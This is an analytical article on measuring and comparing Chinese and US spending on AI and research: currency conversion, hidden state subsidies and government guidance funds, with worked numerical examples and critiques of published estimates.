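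*The Economist* published a simple version of the adjustment, made with Robertson's help and quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Real Military Spending*. It adjusts soldiers' pay for differences in wages, adjusts operating costs for differences in general prices, and leaves equipment at the market exchange rate. Suppose a country spends 40% of a 100 billion yuan military budget on pay, 30% on operations and 30% on equipment, and its soldiers cost a quarter as much as American ones. The adjusted budget is worth about $37 billion, compared with $28.6 billion at PPP and $14.9 billion at the market rate.

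Converting at PPP understates China's military spending, because armies spend a lot on people, who are even cheaper in China than the average good, but it overstates spending by Chinese AI companies, which buy a lot of chips. It could understate or overstate a military AI budget, depending on how much of the budget pays for staff.

*The Economist* left equipment at the market exchange rate because much of it is imported and its relative quality is hard to judge. But China makes most of its own weapons, so the method may still understate what its armed forces get for their money.

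### A price correction mistaken for growth

In 1976, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) roughly doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending in rubles, mostly because better price information showed that Soviet weapons cost far more rubles than analysts had thought. The agency's estimates of the number of Soviet tanks, missiles and soldiers stayed largely the same, but some American commentators took the new spending figure as evidence of a rapid military build-up.

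Actual Soviet defense spending grew much more slowly. In *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* (1977), the CIA estimated that it rose 4 to 5% a year, from 40–45 billion rubles in 1970 to 52–57 billion in 1976, at 1970 prices. Spending thus grew by a little over a quarter in six years, whereas the price correction had doubled the estimate in a single revision.

The correction changed the picture of the Soviet economy, but it didn't mean that the Soviet army was any stronger. If the same weapons cost twice as many rubles, defence took up a much larger share of the country's output than analysts had believed, and its arms factories were less efficient.

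American analysts also estimated Soviet defence in dollars, by working out what the same soldiers and weapons would cost at US prices. The CIA's *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76* gives a Soviet total of about $120 billion for 1976, roughly a third more than the United States spent. This figure used no ruble prices, so new information about them did not affect it. But it had the index-number problem, because it valued millions of Soviet conscripts at American military pay. Soviet planners who had to pay such wages would surely have chosen a smaller army. At Soviet prices, the Soviet lead in spending would probably have been smaller.

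Some critics doubted that prices explained the whole revision. The agency had earlier told Congress that weapons and construction took about 20% of Soviet defence spending in 1972, and it now put their share at about 40%. Because its estimate of total spending had also doubled, the estimated cost of these items had risen about fourfold. The critics thought such a large error suggested that the analysts had also missed some real growth in weapons production.

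The same mistake is easy to make with Chinese figures today. Lowering China's PPP from 4 to 3.5 raises every Chinese total at PPP by 14%, even if China has built no new laboratories or data centres. An analyst who takes one year's figure from an old publication and the next year's from a new one may report this revision as growth. Recalculating the earlier year with the new prices before comparing the two avoids the error.

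### Has China overtaken the United States in research spending?

Comparisons of total R&D spending show how much the conversion can matter. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles these statistics, gives three answers for China's R&D in 2024:

| Conversion | China's R&D as a share of the US total, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Latest PPP (3.5 yuan to the dollar) | 102% |
| 2020 PPP (4 yuan to the dollar) | about 90–95% |
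| Market rate | about 50% |

China spends more on R&D than the United States at the latest purchasing power parity (PPP), but not at the 2020 one. A lead of 2% is too small to mean much when the choice of PPP can move the result by about 10 percentage points. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) uses 2015 PPPs and finds a near tie, with $785.9 billion for China and $781.8 billion for the United States. The OECD warns that PPPs are designed for GDP rather than R&D, and that statisticians may revise them significantly.

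The OECD's explanation also misstates the market rate as 6 yuan to the dollar. Its own percentages imply about 7.1, close to the actual rate in 2024. At a rate of 6, China's share would have been about 60% instead of 50%.

China's R&D spending rose by 8.2% in 2025 to 3.93 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, converts this to $584.5 billion, which implies a rate of 6.72 yuan per dollar, close to the market rate when it published the article in October 2026. The same spending would be about $553 billion at the 2024 rate of about 7.1, and $1.12 trillion at a PPP of 3.5. A reader who compared Xinhua's dollar figure with an American total at PPP would conclude that China was still far behind, while a reader who used the OECD's method would find the two countries close together.

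The choice between market rates and PPP also matters for Europe, though less than for China. In 2024 the European Union's R&D spending was 43% of the American total at market rates and 60% at PPP. Switching to PPP multiplies the EU's percentage by 1.4 and China's by 2.

These totals cover all research, including drugs, cars and aircraft, so they are weak evidence about AI. Caixin's *China Poised to Overtake U.S. as Top Public Science Funder* (2026) reports a forecast with the same limitation, from the Nature Index, which tracks research output in the natural and health sciences. The forecast is that China will become the world's largest public funder of science within two to three years. It draws on research at the University of California, San Diego, that adjusts government R&D spending for PPP. If that adjustment is close to the OECD's, China's government would still be spending only about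 half as much as the US government at market rates when it takes the lead in PPP terms.

PPP is easier to defend for public science than for AI data centres, because much public research money pays for staff and buildings. The forecast also depends on US spending. The OECD reports that the US government's R&D budget fell by 7.9% in real terms in 2025, and further cuts would bring the crossover closer without any extra Chinese spending.

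### Which conversion answers which question

Market rates show what money can buy from abroad, such as imported chips, rented foreign servers or a stake in a foreign company. Anyone can also look them up each day, whereas a PPP is an estimate that arrives years late. But market rates change for reasons unrelated to AI. *Comparing International R&D Expenditures*, from the US government's science statistics agency (NCSES), lists currency speculation, political events, wars and official intervention among them. The yuan's rise from about 7.1 to 6.7 to the dollar since 2024 has made every Chinese budget look about 6% larger in dollars.

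PPP is better for comparing how much work a country can pay for at home. NCSES describes it as the preferred international standard for R&D, and it suits a university department or a team of software engineers fairly well. For a project whose cost is mostly chips, the formula with separate prices is better than either single rate, even when the analyst has to guess the chip share and show a range.

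Some questions can be answered without an exchange rate or a PPP. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that tracks military spending, notes that some people use such figures to judge a country's capacity to wage war and others to judge the burden on its economy. For the burden, spending as a share of GDP is enough. The same measure works for R&D. China spent 2.8% of its GDP on R&D in 2025, slightly above the OECD average of 2.72%.

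Stanford HAI's ratio of 23 to 1 for private AI investment is reasonable for comparing finance, but too high as a measure of how many engineers each country's AI companies could hire. Using a PPP rate of 3.5 yuan to the dollar would lower it to about 12 to 1. For start-ups that spend most of their money renting advanced chips, the ratio would be close to 23 to 1, or higher if those chips cost more in China.

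## State subsidies that appear in no AI budget

Governments can support AI by making its inputs cheaper, without recording the cost as AI spending. A city might sell land to a cloud company at half price, or a state bank might lend to it below the market rate. Deal databases omit this support, and capex shows only the reduced price the company paid.

An analyst who tries to add the missing support can easily count it twice. Suppose electricity normally costs the same in China and the United States, but a Chinese data centre gets it at half price and pays 100 million yuan. Adjusting that bill for the discounted price already values the power at 200 million yuan. Adding the 100 million yuan subsidy as well would wrongly raise the total to 300 million.

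### What record each subsidy leaves

| Channel | Record | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash grants | Income in the recipient's accounts | Anyone, if the company publishes detailed accounts |
| Tax relief | A refund or a smaller tax bill | The tax authority; outsiders only roughly |
| Below-market loans | Loan balances and interest payments | The bank; outsiders who choose a benchmark rate |
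| Cheap land | Sale prices in the land registry | Researchers, where the registry is public |
| Cheap electricity | Power bills and local price notices | The grid company and the local government |
| Compute vouchers | The city's announcement and its payments | The city government |
| Rules favouring domestic chips | Often no payment by the state at all | Buyers who know what foreign chips would have cost |

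A compute voucher is a credit from a local government that covers part of a company's bill for rented computing capacity. The government pays only what companies redeem, which can be much less than the announced total because a company must usually pay the rest of the bill itself.

Purchasing rules are the hardest to value. In *Red Ink*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy (2022) suggest that public procurement may be the largest tool missing from their estimate of Chinese industrial policy. The Chinese state can steer purchases by state-owned companies as well as by ministries, and the revenues of those companies, excluding financial ones, equalled 66% of GDP in 2021.

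Such rules can help one part of the AI industry at the expense of another. If Alibaba must buy domestic chips that cost 25% more per unit of computing power, Chinese chipmakers gain sales, but Alibaba's 10 billion yuan buys only as much computing power as 8 billion would have bought otherwise. Counting the extra 2 billion yuan as support for Chinese AI would ignore the fact that Alibaba paid it.

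### How to measure a subsidy

Grants are the easiest subsidies to measure, because listed companies report them. DiPippo and colleagues found 281 billion yuan of subsidies in the accounts of listed Chinese companies for 2019. But most companies are unlisted, and the figures rarely show what a grant was for.

Announcements of grant programmes don't always show which companies received money. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Luong, 2024) describes 10 billion yuan of central government grants for 2021–2025 to "Little Giants", smaller companies in strategic industries. There were 12,756 Little Giants by July 2023, and Luong found it hard to tell whether all of them had received funding. They had also raised about 1.6 trillion yuan since 2018, around 160 times the value of the grants, so counting all their funding as state support would greatly overstate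 it.

The subsidy in a tax break is the tax a company would have owed under the normal rules minus the tax it did owe. China's standard corporate tax rate is 25%, and certified high-technology companies pay 15%. A certified company with 10 billion yuan of taxable profit in a year therefore saves 1 billion yuan. Analysts can disagree about which rules are normal, especially when most companies in an industry qualify for the lower rate.

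Loans require the price-gap method, which compares what the borrower pays with what a commercial lender would charge:

subsidy per year = principal × (market rate − rate paid)

If a state bank lends 10 billion yuan at 2% when the market rate is 5%, the subsidy is 3% of the loan, or 300 million yuan a year. A headline that reports 10 billion yuan of state support makes the annual subsidy look about 33 times as large as it is. If the whole loan is repaid after five years, the subsidy totals 1.5 billion yuan. The principal isn't part of the subsidy because the bank expects it back, and a proper market rate already includes a charge for the risk of default.

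The same method works for land and electricity, using quantity instead of principal and prices instead of interest rates. DiPippo and colleagues applied it to land by comparing the prices companies negotiated with local governments to market prices. Their data ended in 2017, so they used an average of earlier years to estimate a subsidy of 206 billion yuan in 2019.

### The Bank of China's trillion yuan

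In January 2025 the Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank, said it would provide at least 1 trillion yuan of "special comprehensive financial support" to the AI industry over five years. Wccftech's *As DeepSeek Rocks the Western Tech Moat, China Pledges 1 Trillion Yuan* presented this as new funding from China and compared it with Stargate's $500 billion. ForkLog ran the headline *China Allocates $137.5 Billion for AI Race*, although its article mentions that the plan includes property insurance.

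The subsidy in this plan is probably a small part of the trillion yuan. DiPippo and colleagues estimate that state-owned companies pay about 0.5 percentage points less interest on bank loans than private companies do. If AI companies received that discount on the full trillion for all five years, the subsidy would total 25 billion yuan. A discount of 3 points would make it 150 billion. The headline figure is about 7 to 40 times these amounts, which assume that the bank lends everything on the first day. Slower lending would make the subsidy smaller.

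It is also unclear how much of the lending is new. According to Bank of China's *Empowering Innovation through Technology Finance*, the bank's credit balance with AI companies had passed 400 billion yuan by mid-2025, with about 82 billion more in equity, debt, insurance and leasing. Together, these amount to nearly half of the plan's five-year total within about five months. But a credit balance counts all outstanding loans, so it can include some made before the plan, and the bank would surely have lent to some of these companies without it.

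The bank has since pledged the same sum, at least 1 trillion yuan over five years, to biomedicine, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Bank of China unveils 1 trillion yuan biomedicine support plan in Shanghai* (2026). The AI figure therefore looks more like a lending target for a favoured industry than a calculated cost. Adding it to Chinese capex would also double-count any money a company borrowed from the bank to build a data centre.

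Some state loans to AI companies are tiny by comparison. State banks now offer loans, typically of several million yuan, based on a borrower's computing power or use of AI models, according to Caixin's *Chinese Banks Launch ‘Token Loans’ to Fund AI Firms* (2026). An interest rate one percentage point below the commercial rate would save the borrower 50,000 yuan a year, or about $7,500, on a loan of 5 million yuan. That saving may understate the benefit, because a start-up with few assets might not get a commercial loan at any interest rate.

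### Cheap power for domestic chips

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for some large data centres that used domestic chips. The provinces were Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, and data centres that used foreign chips did not qualify, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *China, subsidies to reduce bills for those not using Nvidia Ai chips*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips* reports a discounted price of about 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour and says some cash incentives could cover a data centre's running costs for about a year. Both articles rely on the Financial Times and its unnamed sources, so they don't independently confirm its report.

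The price gap gives a rough idea of the subsidy's size. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours. If the discount cuts the price from 0.8 to 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the subsidy is about 350 million yuan ($52 million) a year. OpenAI's contract with Oracle works out at about $1.3 billion a year for 100 megawatts of computing capacity, so the subsidy would be only about 4% of what an American developer pays to rent a data centre of that size.

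Much of the discount may only offset a cost that Beijing imposed. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) reports that the subsidies followed a September 2025 ban on certain Nvidia chips, and that the ban raised companies' electricity costs because the Chinese alternatives are less energy-efficient. If a domestic chip needs twice as much electricity for the same work, half-price power brings the bill back to what it would have been with Nvidia chips. The local government still pays for the discount, but the AI developer is no better off than before the ban.

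### Estimates of Chinese industrial policy

No public estimate totals the support AI receives through all these channels. The main estimates cover industrial policy as a whole, meaning state support for chosen companies or industries, and they differ widely.

| Estimate | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DiPippo and colleagues | State-owned companies and listed private ones, 2019 | At least 1.73% of China's GDP |
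| Kennedy's revision, reported by The Wire China | The same estimate with different assumptions | About 4.9% of GDP |
| Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025), in *Industrial Policy in China* | State-owned and private companies in favoured sectors | About 4% of GDP a year |
| OECD | Large manufacturers worldwide, 2024 | 1.3% of the companies' revenue |

The total in *Red Ink* is 1.71 trillion yuan, or $248 billion at the market exchange rate and $407 billion at PPP. The largest item is cheap credit, at 509 billion yuan. Direct subsidies come to 437 billion and tax refunds to 410 billion, before a correction for overlap with research support. DiPippo and colleagues count only 10% of the money invested by state investment funds as a subsidy, assuming that the funds overpay by about that much. The smallest item, swaps of company debt for shares, is worth 4.5 billion yuan, which the text converts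 to $650 billion instead of $650 million. The error didn't affect the total, but anyone who recomputed the total with that dollar figure would have more than tripled it.

DiPippo and colleagues estimated cautiously. They scaled up the subsidies of listed state-owned companies to cover unlisted ones, but couldn't do the same for private companies because China does not publish their total revenue. Their estimate therefore leaves out grants and tax refunds to unlisted private companies, which include some of China's leading technology firms. Scott Kennedy, one of the three researchers, later changed the assumptions and got 4.9% of GDP, or about $700 billion, nearly three times the original figure.

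The International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper by Garcia-Macia and colleagues uses listed companies' accounts and the land registry to estimate cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land. Its figure of 4% of GDP would have been about $570 billion in 2019. Part of the gap with *Red Ink* probably comes from private companies, and part from tax. *Red Ink* measures most tax relief through refunds, which don't capture the benefit to a company that pays a lower rate. Earlier IMF work also estimated the credit advantage of state-owned companies at about twice the *Red Ink* figure.

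More subsidy does not necessarily mean more output. Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimate that industrial policy lowers China's productivity by about 1.2% because it misallocates labour and capital. A country that spends 4% of GDP supporting companies may get much less than that in extra capacity.

The OECD (2026) tracks subsidies company by company because governments disclose so little. Its MAGIC database records grants, tax concessions and below-market loans that companies received from any level of government, including cities and counties. It covers 525 of the world's largest industrial companies, according to the Financial Times' *Chinese firms’ market share gains driven by subsidies, says OECD*. These companies received $108 billion in subsidies in 2024, slightly below the 2023 record. Between 2005 and 2024, Chinese companies received three to eight times as much support, relative to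 revenue, as companies based in OECD countries.

These percentages of revenue can't be compared with percentages of GDP, and they can fall while subsidies rise. Semiconductor companies received more support in 2024 than in 2023, but their sales grew 30%, so the ratio declined slightly. The OECD also groups companies by headquarters or main place of production, so a subsidy that an American company receives from a Chinese city can count toward the American figure.

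### Which interest rate is the market rate?

The OECD's comparison depends heavily on the interest rate used as a benchmark for loans. Li (2026), in *China Subsidy Estimates Depend on an Interest-Rate Yardstick*, objects that the OECD appears to compare Chinese loans with the loan prime rate, a reference rate for lending to customers, but compares loans elsewhere with the lower rates at which banks lend to each other. In March 2026, nearly 49% of new yuan loans were priced below the loan prime rate, and it's hard to believe that all of them were subsidized.

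Li, a researcher at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, estimated loan subsidies to 147 large listed Chinese companies for 2019–2024 using different benchmark interest rates. The estimate based on the loan prime rate was nearly 6 times as large as the one based on an interbank rate, and nearly 17 times as large as the one based on a government bond yield.

Such large multiples can come from small differences in interest rates. Suppose a company borrows 10 billion yuan at 2.5%. Against a benchmark of 3%, the subsidy is 50 million yuan a year, but against 2.6% it is 10 million. The OECD's full method also adds a charge for the borrower's credit risk, which makes the choice of benchmark matter less. With a charge of one percentage point, the two subsidies become 150 million and 110 million yuan, so the larger is about 1.4 times the smaller instead of 5 times. Li accepts that the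 OECD's full estimate would not shrink by the multiples in the test.

Li's criticism is reasonable, but an interbank rate would not be a true market rate for China either. The state owns about 60% of the banking sector by the narrow definition in *Red Ink* and influences the rest, so every Chinese interest rate partly reflects government policy.

The dispute matters less for AI than for steel. The OECD finds that cheap loans are not very large in technology industries, which rely more on selling shares than on borrowing. *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*, by Zhu and Guo, uses data on more than 5,300 listed companies to argue similarly that China's newer industries increasingly fund their growth with profits and equity rather than cheap credit. But the OECD does not yet count subsidies that governments provide by buying shares,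 so its database may miss the kind of subsidy that matters most to technology companies.

### Why nobody can read off the AI share

MAGIC's 15 sectors include semiconductors and telecommunications equipment but not software or cloud computing, so it omits an AI laboratory's tax relief or a cloud company's cheap electricity. Even its semiconductor figures, which show Chinese companies receiving subsidies of nearly 10% of revenue in 2021 and 2022, include chips for cars and washing machines. *Red Ink* shows that software and technology hardware companies receive some of the largest subsidies relative to their profits, but most of those companies do not specialise in AI.

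The published estimates offer no good way to work out what share of the subsidies goes to AI, and a guess can greatly change the comparison between countries. If 5% of the *Red Ink* total went to AI, to use an invented figure, that would be $12.4 billion, as much as private investors put into Chinese AI companies in 2025. Adding it to the private total would make the American lead about 12 to 1 instead of 23 to 1, not counting any American subsidies. With the IMF's estimate of 4% of GDP, the same 5% would be about $29 billion, and the lead would be about 7 to 1.

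### The same test for the United States

DiPippo and colleagues found that China spent more than twice as much on industrial policy as the United States in 2019. But American support takes forms that are easy to overlook. The OECD finds that American manufacturers benefit mainly from tax concessions, whereas European ones get more of their support as grants. Counting only grants would therefore understate American support relative to European support.

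Many American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. If a state with a 6% sales tax exempts $10 billion of servers, it gives up $600 million, and it gives up more each time the owner replaces them. No money leaves the state treasury, so the exemption doesn't appear in any spending budget. A state may publish an estimate of the lost revenue, but the estimate often doesn't show how much each company saved.

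Accelerated depreciation is a federal tax break that lets companies deduct the cost of equipment sooner. A 2025 tax law again lets them deduct the full cost of servers in the first year. If a company deducts $10 billion of servers this way instead of evenly over five years, at the federal tax rate of 21% it pays $1.68 billion less in the first year and $420 million more in each of the next four. Its total tax bill stays the same, so the subsidy is only the value of paying later, about $190 million at an interest rate of 5%.

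Reporting the first-year tax saving would overstate this subsidy about ninefold, the same mistake as reporting a loan's principal as the subsidy. If all of the $720 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend in 2026 qualified, the first-year tax saving would be $121 billion, but the subsidy would be about $14 billion. The actual subsidy is smaller because buildings and servers abroad generally don't qualify.

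Support for chip factories is larger relative to the money companies spend. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for manufacturing incentives, mostly grants, and created a 25% tax credit for investment in chip factories. Congress raised the credit to 35% in 2025, so a company that spends $20 billion on a qualifying factory can claim up to $7 billion. The government names the companies that win grants but not those that claim the credit, because tax returns are confidential, and the credit has no overall limit. As in China, the factories may also make chips unrelated to AI.

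Federal equity stakes need different treatment. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded to the company. *Red Ink* counts a share purchase as a subsidy only to the extent that the government pays more than the market price. The government paid less than that for Intel's shares, so by this definition the purchase itself contained no subsidy. Counting the $8.9 billion both as grants and as a state investment would count the same money twice, and calling it grants would ignore the shares the government received.

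Disclosure has improved somewhat in the United States, where accounting rules have required companies since 2021 to report government assistance in the notes to their accounts, according to the OECD. But in China, many companies that used to list each grant now publish a single total under "other income", and several large state-owned companies have taken their accounts offline. As a result, the OECD could not estimate subsidies to Chinese aerospace companies for 2024. Governments' own reports are no substitute, since 70% of World Trade Organization members filed no subsidy notification in 2025. If these trends continue, measured subsidies could rise in the United States and fall in China without any change in what either government provides.

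## Government guidance funds

Chinese governments also support companies by buying shares in them, often through guidance funds. Stanford HAI cites these funds as one reason its private investment figures probably understate Chinese spending on AI. It gives an estimate that the funds invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies. The AI total is about 15 times what private investors put into Chinese AI companies in 2025, but it covers 24 years.

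### How a fund raises and spends money

Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, drew on hundreds of Chinese-language documents for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A typical fund goes through five steps:

1. A ministry, province or city creates the fund and sets a target for how much it should raise.
2. This sponsor pays 20 to 30% of the target from its own budget.
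3. It tries to raise the rest from other investors, whose money is known in China as "social capital".
4. A manager buys shares in companies, or puts money into other funds (sub-funds) that buy them.
5. Years later, the fund sells its shares, and the investors get back whatever the sale brings.

Suppose a city announces a fund of 10 billion yuan. The city pays in 2.5 billion and raises another 4 billion, so the fund has 6.5 billion. The manager invests 5 billion of that, including 1 billion in AI companies. A journalist could describe this as a fund of 10, 6.5, 5 or 1 billion yuan, but only the 1 billion is AI investment.

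The term "social capital" covers any money from outside the government's budget, including money from state-owned companies and state banks, so it isn't necessarily private. The first phase of China's national chip fund had no private investors, according to a Chinese commentary that Luong and colleagues quote. The finance ministry held 26%, the investment arm of a state development bank 23%, and the national tobacco company 14%.

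Sub-funds make double counting easy. If a national fund puts its 10 billion yuan into a regional fund of 15 billion, which puts everything into sub-funds totalling 60 billion, the three layers add up to 85 billion yuan, but only 60 billion can reach companies.

### Target, raised, invested, invested in AI

| Total | Estimate for all of China | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 11 trillion yuan ($1.55 trillion) | Early 2020 |
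| Raised | 4.76 trillion yuan ($672 billion) | Early 2020 |
| Invested, all industries | Up to $912 billion | 2000 to mid-2023 |
| Invested in AI companies | $184 billion | 2000 to 2023 |

According to Luong and colleagues, China's 1,741 guidance funds had raised only 43% of their combined target by early 2020, so using the target to measure the money available overstated it by a factor of 2.3. The error was larger the year before, when ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank, used a $1.7 trillion target in a headline although the funds had raised $530 billion.

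Investors usually commit a sum and pay it in over several years, so a fund may not yet hold all the money it has raised. Lianhe Ratings (2026), in *新规破解科创投资痛点*, counts 2,023 guidance funds with commitments of 6.44 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, or about $900 billion at that year's exchange rate.

Guidance funds can leave even paid-in money uninvested. China's National Audit Office checked a sample of provincial venture capital guidance funds in 2018 and found that one in six had never made an outside investment. Luong and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of good companies and capable managers, and to rules that limited many funds to one region or industry.

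### Where the $912 billion and $184 billion come from

Both figures come from Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*. They combined two commercial databases of Chinese investment deals with Tianyancha, a database of company registrations that lists the shareholders of some 80 million businesses. Because 73% of the money goes to another fund first, they traced each chain of shareholdings through up to four layers, which linked over 90% of the money to companies that produce goods or services. Their data cover 1,863 government funds, 6,514 intermediate funds and 45,419 companies.

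To find the AI companies, they searched the description of business activities in each company's registration. Their keywords included "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", but also "big data", "image processing", "robotics" and "automation". About 1.4 million companies matched, and 9,623 of these had received money from government funds.

This definition is much broader than the four search terms behind Stanford HAI's private figures. A company that installs conveyor belts could match "automation", and all the money it received would count as AI investment. The $184 billion therefore probably includes a lot of money that Stanford HAI's method would leave out. It also misses some funding, because the researchers couldn't trace all the money to companies, and they warn that the deal databases favour late-stage, successful deals.

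It is less clear what the $912 billion measures. Beraja and colleagues describe it in one place as the funds' total capital and in another as the amount the funds invested in the decade before mid-2023. Stanford HAI describes it as money deployed since 2000. Lianhe's total for commitments is close to $912 billion, which suggests the figure is capital raised.

The AI share also suggests that the funds invested less than $912 billion. Beraja and colleagues report that AI companies received 23% of the money invested, but $184 billion is only 20% of $912 billion. If both the 23% and the $184 billion are right, the funds invested about $800 billion. The untraced money could account for most of the difference between that total and $912 billion.

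Summaries have added errors. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from the university's China research centre, describes 23% of the $912 billion as going to 1.4 million AI-related companies, which would be about $150,000 each. But 1.4 million is the number of companies that matched the keywords. The 9,623 that received money got an average of $19 million each.

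### Adding the funds to private investment

To correct Stanford HAI's ratio of 23 to 1 for 2025, an analyst needs to know how much guidance funds invested in AI that year. Beraja and colleagues' data end in 2023, so the analyst has to assume how the $184 billion was spread over the years and then extend that pattern to 2025.

| Assumption about guidance funds | Added to China's $12.4 billion | US–China ratio |
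|---|---|---|
| No additional money | $0 | 23 to 1 |
| Spread evenly over 24 years | $7.7 billion | 14 to 1 |
| The same, with half already in the private data | $3.8 billion | 18 to 1 |
| Spread evenly over the last ten years | $18.4 billion | 9 to 1 |
| Rising by equal steps from 2015 to 2023, then level | $36.8 billion | 6 to 1 |
| The entire $184 billion in 2025 | $184 billion | 1.5 to 1 |

These rows are all illustrations, and the ratio depends on how much the funds invested each year. The even spread over 24 years is surely wrong for the early 2000s, when there were few guidance funds. Beraja and colleagues found that the funds' AI investment had grown steadily since 2015, which supports the lower ratios. But the number of new funds fell from 238 a year in 2013–2018 to 115 a year afterwards, so investment may have slowed by 2025. The last row is impossible, but it shows that no assumption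 about timing would put China ahead.

The overlap with the private figures is just as uncertain. Beraja and colleagues found that 4,115 of the 9,623 AI companies had received money from both government and private funds, and that these companies made up 52% of the government funds' AI portfolio. The 52% doesn't measure the overlap directly, because government and private funds often invested in the same company in different years, and so in different funding rounds. A database could also include rounds in which only state funds took part.

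Much of China's "private" investment may be state money. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that state-affiliated investors supplied over 90% of the capital committed to China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. Caixin (2025) reports that government funds supply over 80% of the money in China's primary market, where investors buy shares directly from companies. If 90% of the $12.4 billion counted as private came from the state, only $1.2 billion was private, and the ratio for truly private money would be about 230 to 1. Adding guidance funds to the $12.4 billion would then count much of the state's money twice.

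American totals can also include money from foreign governments. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, is one of Stargate's backers and has also invested in OpenAI.

Cumulative totals are a better test of Stanford HAI's remark because they depend much less on timing. Its figures for private investment in 2013–2025 total $757.3 billion for the United States and $131.8 billion for China, a ratio of 5.7 to 1. The guidance funds' $184 billion exceeds China's private total, so even if that total consisted entirely of guidance fund money, at least $52 billion of the funds' money would be missing from it, though the funds may have invested some of that before 2013.

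Adding the $184 billion lowers the cumulative ratio to 2.4 to 1 if there is no overlap, and to 4.1 to 1 if the overlap is as large as possible. Stanford HAI is therefore probably right that its figures understate Chinese investment. However, some of the missing $52 billion could have gone to companies that only the broader keyword list classifies as AI. The $184 billion leaves out whatever the funds have invested since 2023.

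Funds can also invest the same money more than once. If a fund buys shares for 100 million yuan, sells them five years later for the same amount and uses the proceeds to buy shares in another company, it has made 200 million yuan of investments with 100 million yuan of public money. Total purchases over 24 years can therefore exceed what the state paid in.

### Is a share purchase a subsidy?

A guidance fund subsidises a company only to the extent that it pays more than a fair price for its shares. *Red Ink* assumes that state funds overpay by about 10%, which would put the subsidy in the $184 billion at about $18 billion, or less than $1 billion a year. ITIF, by contrast, describes the funds as a massive vehicle for subsidising Chinese technology companies.

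That assumption may be too low for funds that offer generous terms. To attract other investors, a sponsor may agree to cover their losses, according to Luong and colleagues. Sponsors may also give up profit. A new 2 billion yuan fund in Fujian may try giving up 50% of its profit and tolerating losses of 50%, according to a reply to a provincial legislator (福建省财政厅, *关于省十四届人大四次会议第20261635号建议的答复*, 2026). If such a fund made a profit of 400 million yuan, it could hand over 200 million. That would be a subsidy, but nobody could know its size until the fund sold its shares, and it would be zero if the fund made no profit.

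Some share purchases are really loans. Luong and colleagues describe "debt disguised as equity", in which the fund formally buys a stake but the company has to repay the money. The subsidy is then the same as in any below-market loan.

It is also hard to estimate what a Chinese start-up's shares would sell for without the state. When state-affiliated investors supply 90% of the capital, they heavily influence the prices that would serve as the benchmark. A guidance fund that pays a fair price also still benefits a company that no private investor would have backed, and counting only overpayment misses that benefit.

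### Waste, duplication and returns

Guidance-fund money doesn't always build up the industry it is meant to support. Luong and colleagues cite an audit of a fund in the city of Dalian, which found that 11 of 15 projects had failed to meet expectations and 8 were in court when the fund withdrew. In Shandong province, auditors found that nearly 2 billion yuan of guidance-fund money had gone into loans and financial products. Auditors chose which cases to report, so these examples don't show how common such failures are.

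Many provinces start funds for the same industries because local officials follow national priorities. One market research firm, quoted by Luong and colleagues, found that many regions had created AI funds despite having few AI companies. Managers then stretched the rules to find something to invest in. Money in an "AI fund" may therefore end up in a company that does little AI, which is another reason to treat a fund's label with caution.

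Guidance funds can also replace private money. A 2014 study cited by Luong and colleagues found that the funds crowded out private investors in regions with mature venture capital markets. If a guidance fund invests 100 million yuan and private investors withdraw 40 million as a result, total investment in companies rises by only 60 million.

Beraja and colleagues found more encouraging signs. Among AI companies with both government and private investors, about 71% got government money first. Private money was more likely to follow when the government fund had chosen the company directly. The chance of later private investment was 21 percentage points higher after a direct investment by a fund from the company's home region than after an indirect one from elsewhere. The researchers interpret the government's choice as a useful signal. But the funds may have picked companies that private investors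 would have backed anyway, and the researchers acknowledge that government connections or corruption may also play a role.

The number of software products at government-backed AI companies grew by around 500% by the end of 2023, faster than at companies with private backing. This is partly because privately backed companies had about three times as many products when they received their first investment, so each new product added less to their percentage growth. Privately backed companies still produced more software in total, and a count of products doesn't measure their quality or sales. Beraja and colleagues conclude that judging whether the innovation justifies the money requires more evidence.

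### The rules of 2025 and 2026

The Chinese government has acknowledged many of these problems. In January 2025 the General Office of the State Council (2025), which serves China's cabinet, issued rules for government investment funds. Governments may no longer create funds to lure companies from other regions, and in principle the same government may not run duplicate funds in one industry. The rules also encourage funds to reduce quotas for local investment and tell evaluators to accept normal losses instead of judging a fund by a single project or year.

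Two of the changes could make the statistics more reliable. Under the rules, managers' fees should generally depend on the capital paid in or invested, which gives managers less reason to favour an inflated target. Sub-funds should in principle invest directly in companies, which would leave fewer layers at which money could be counted twice. If the rules work, the combined target could fall while actual investment rises, and an analyst who tracked only targets would wrongly conclude that China was cutting back.

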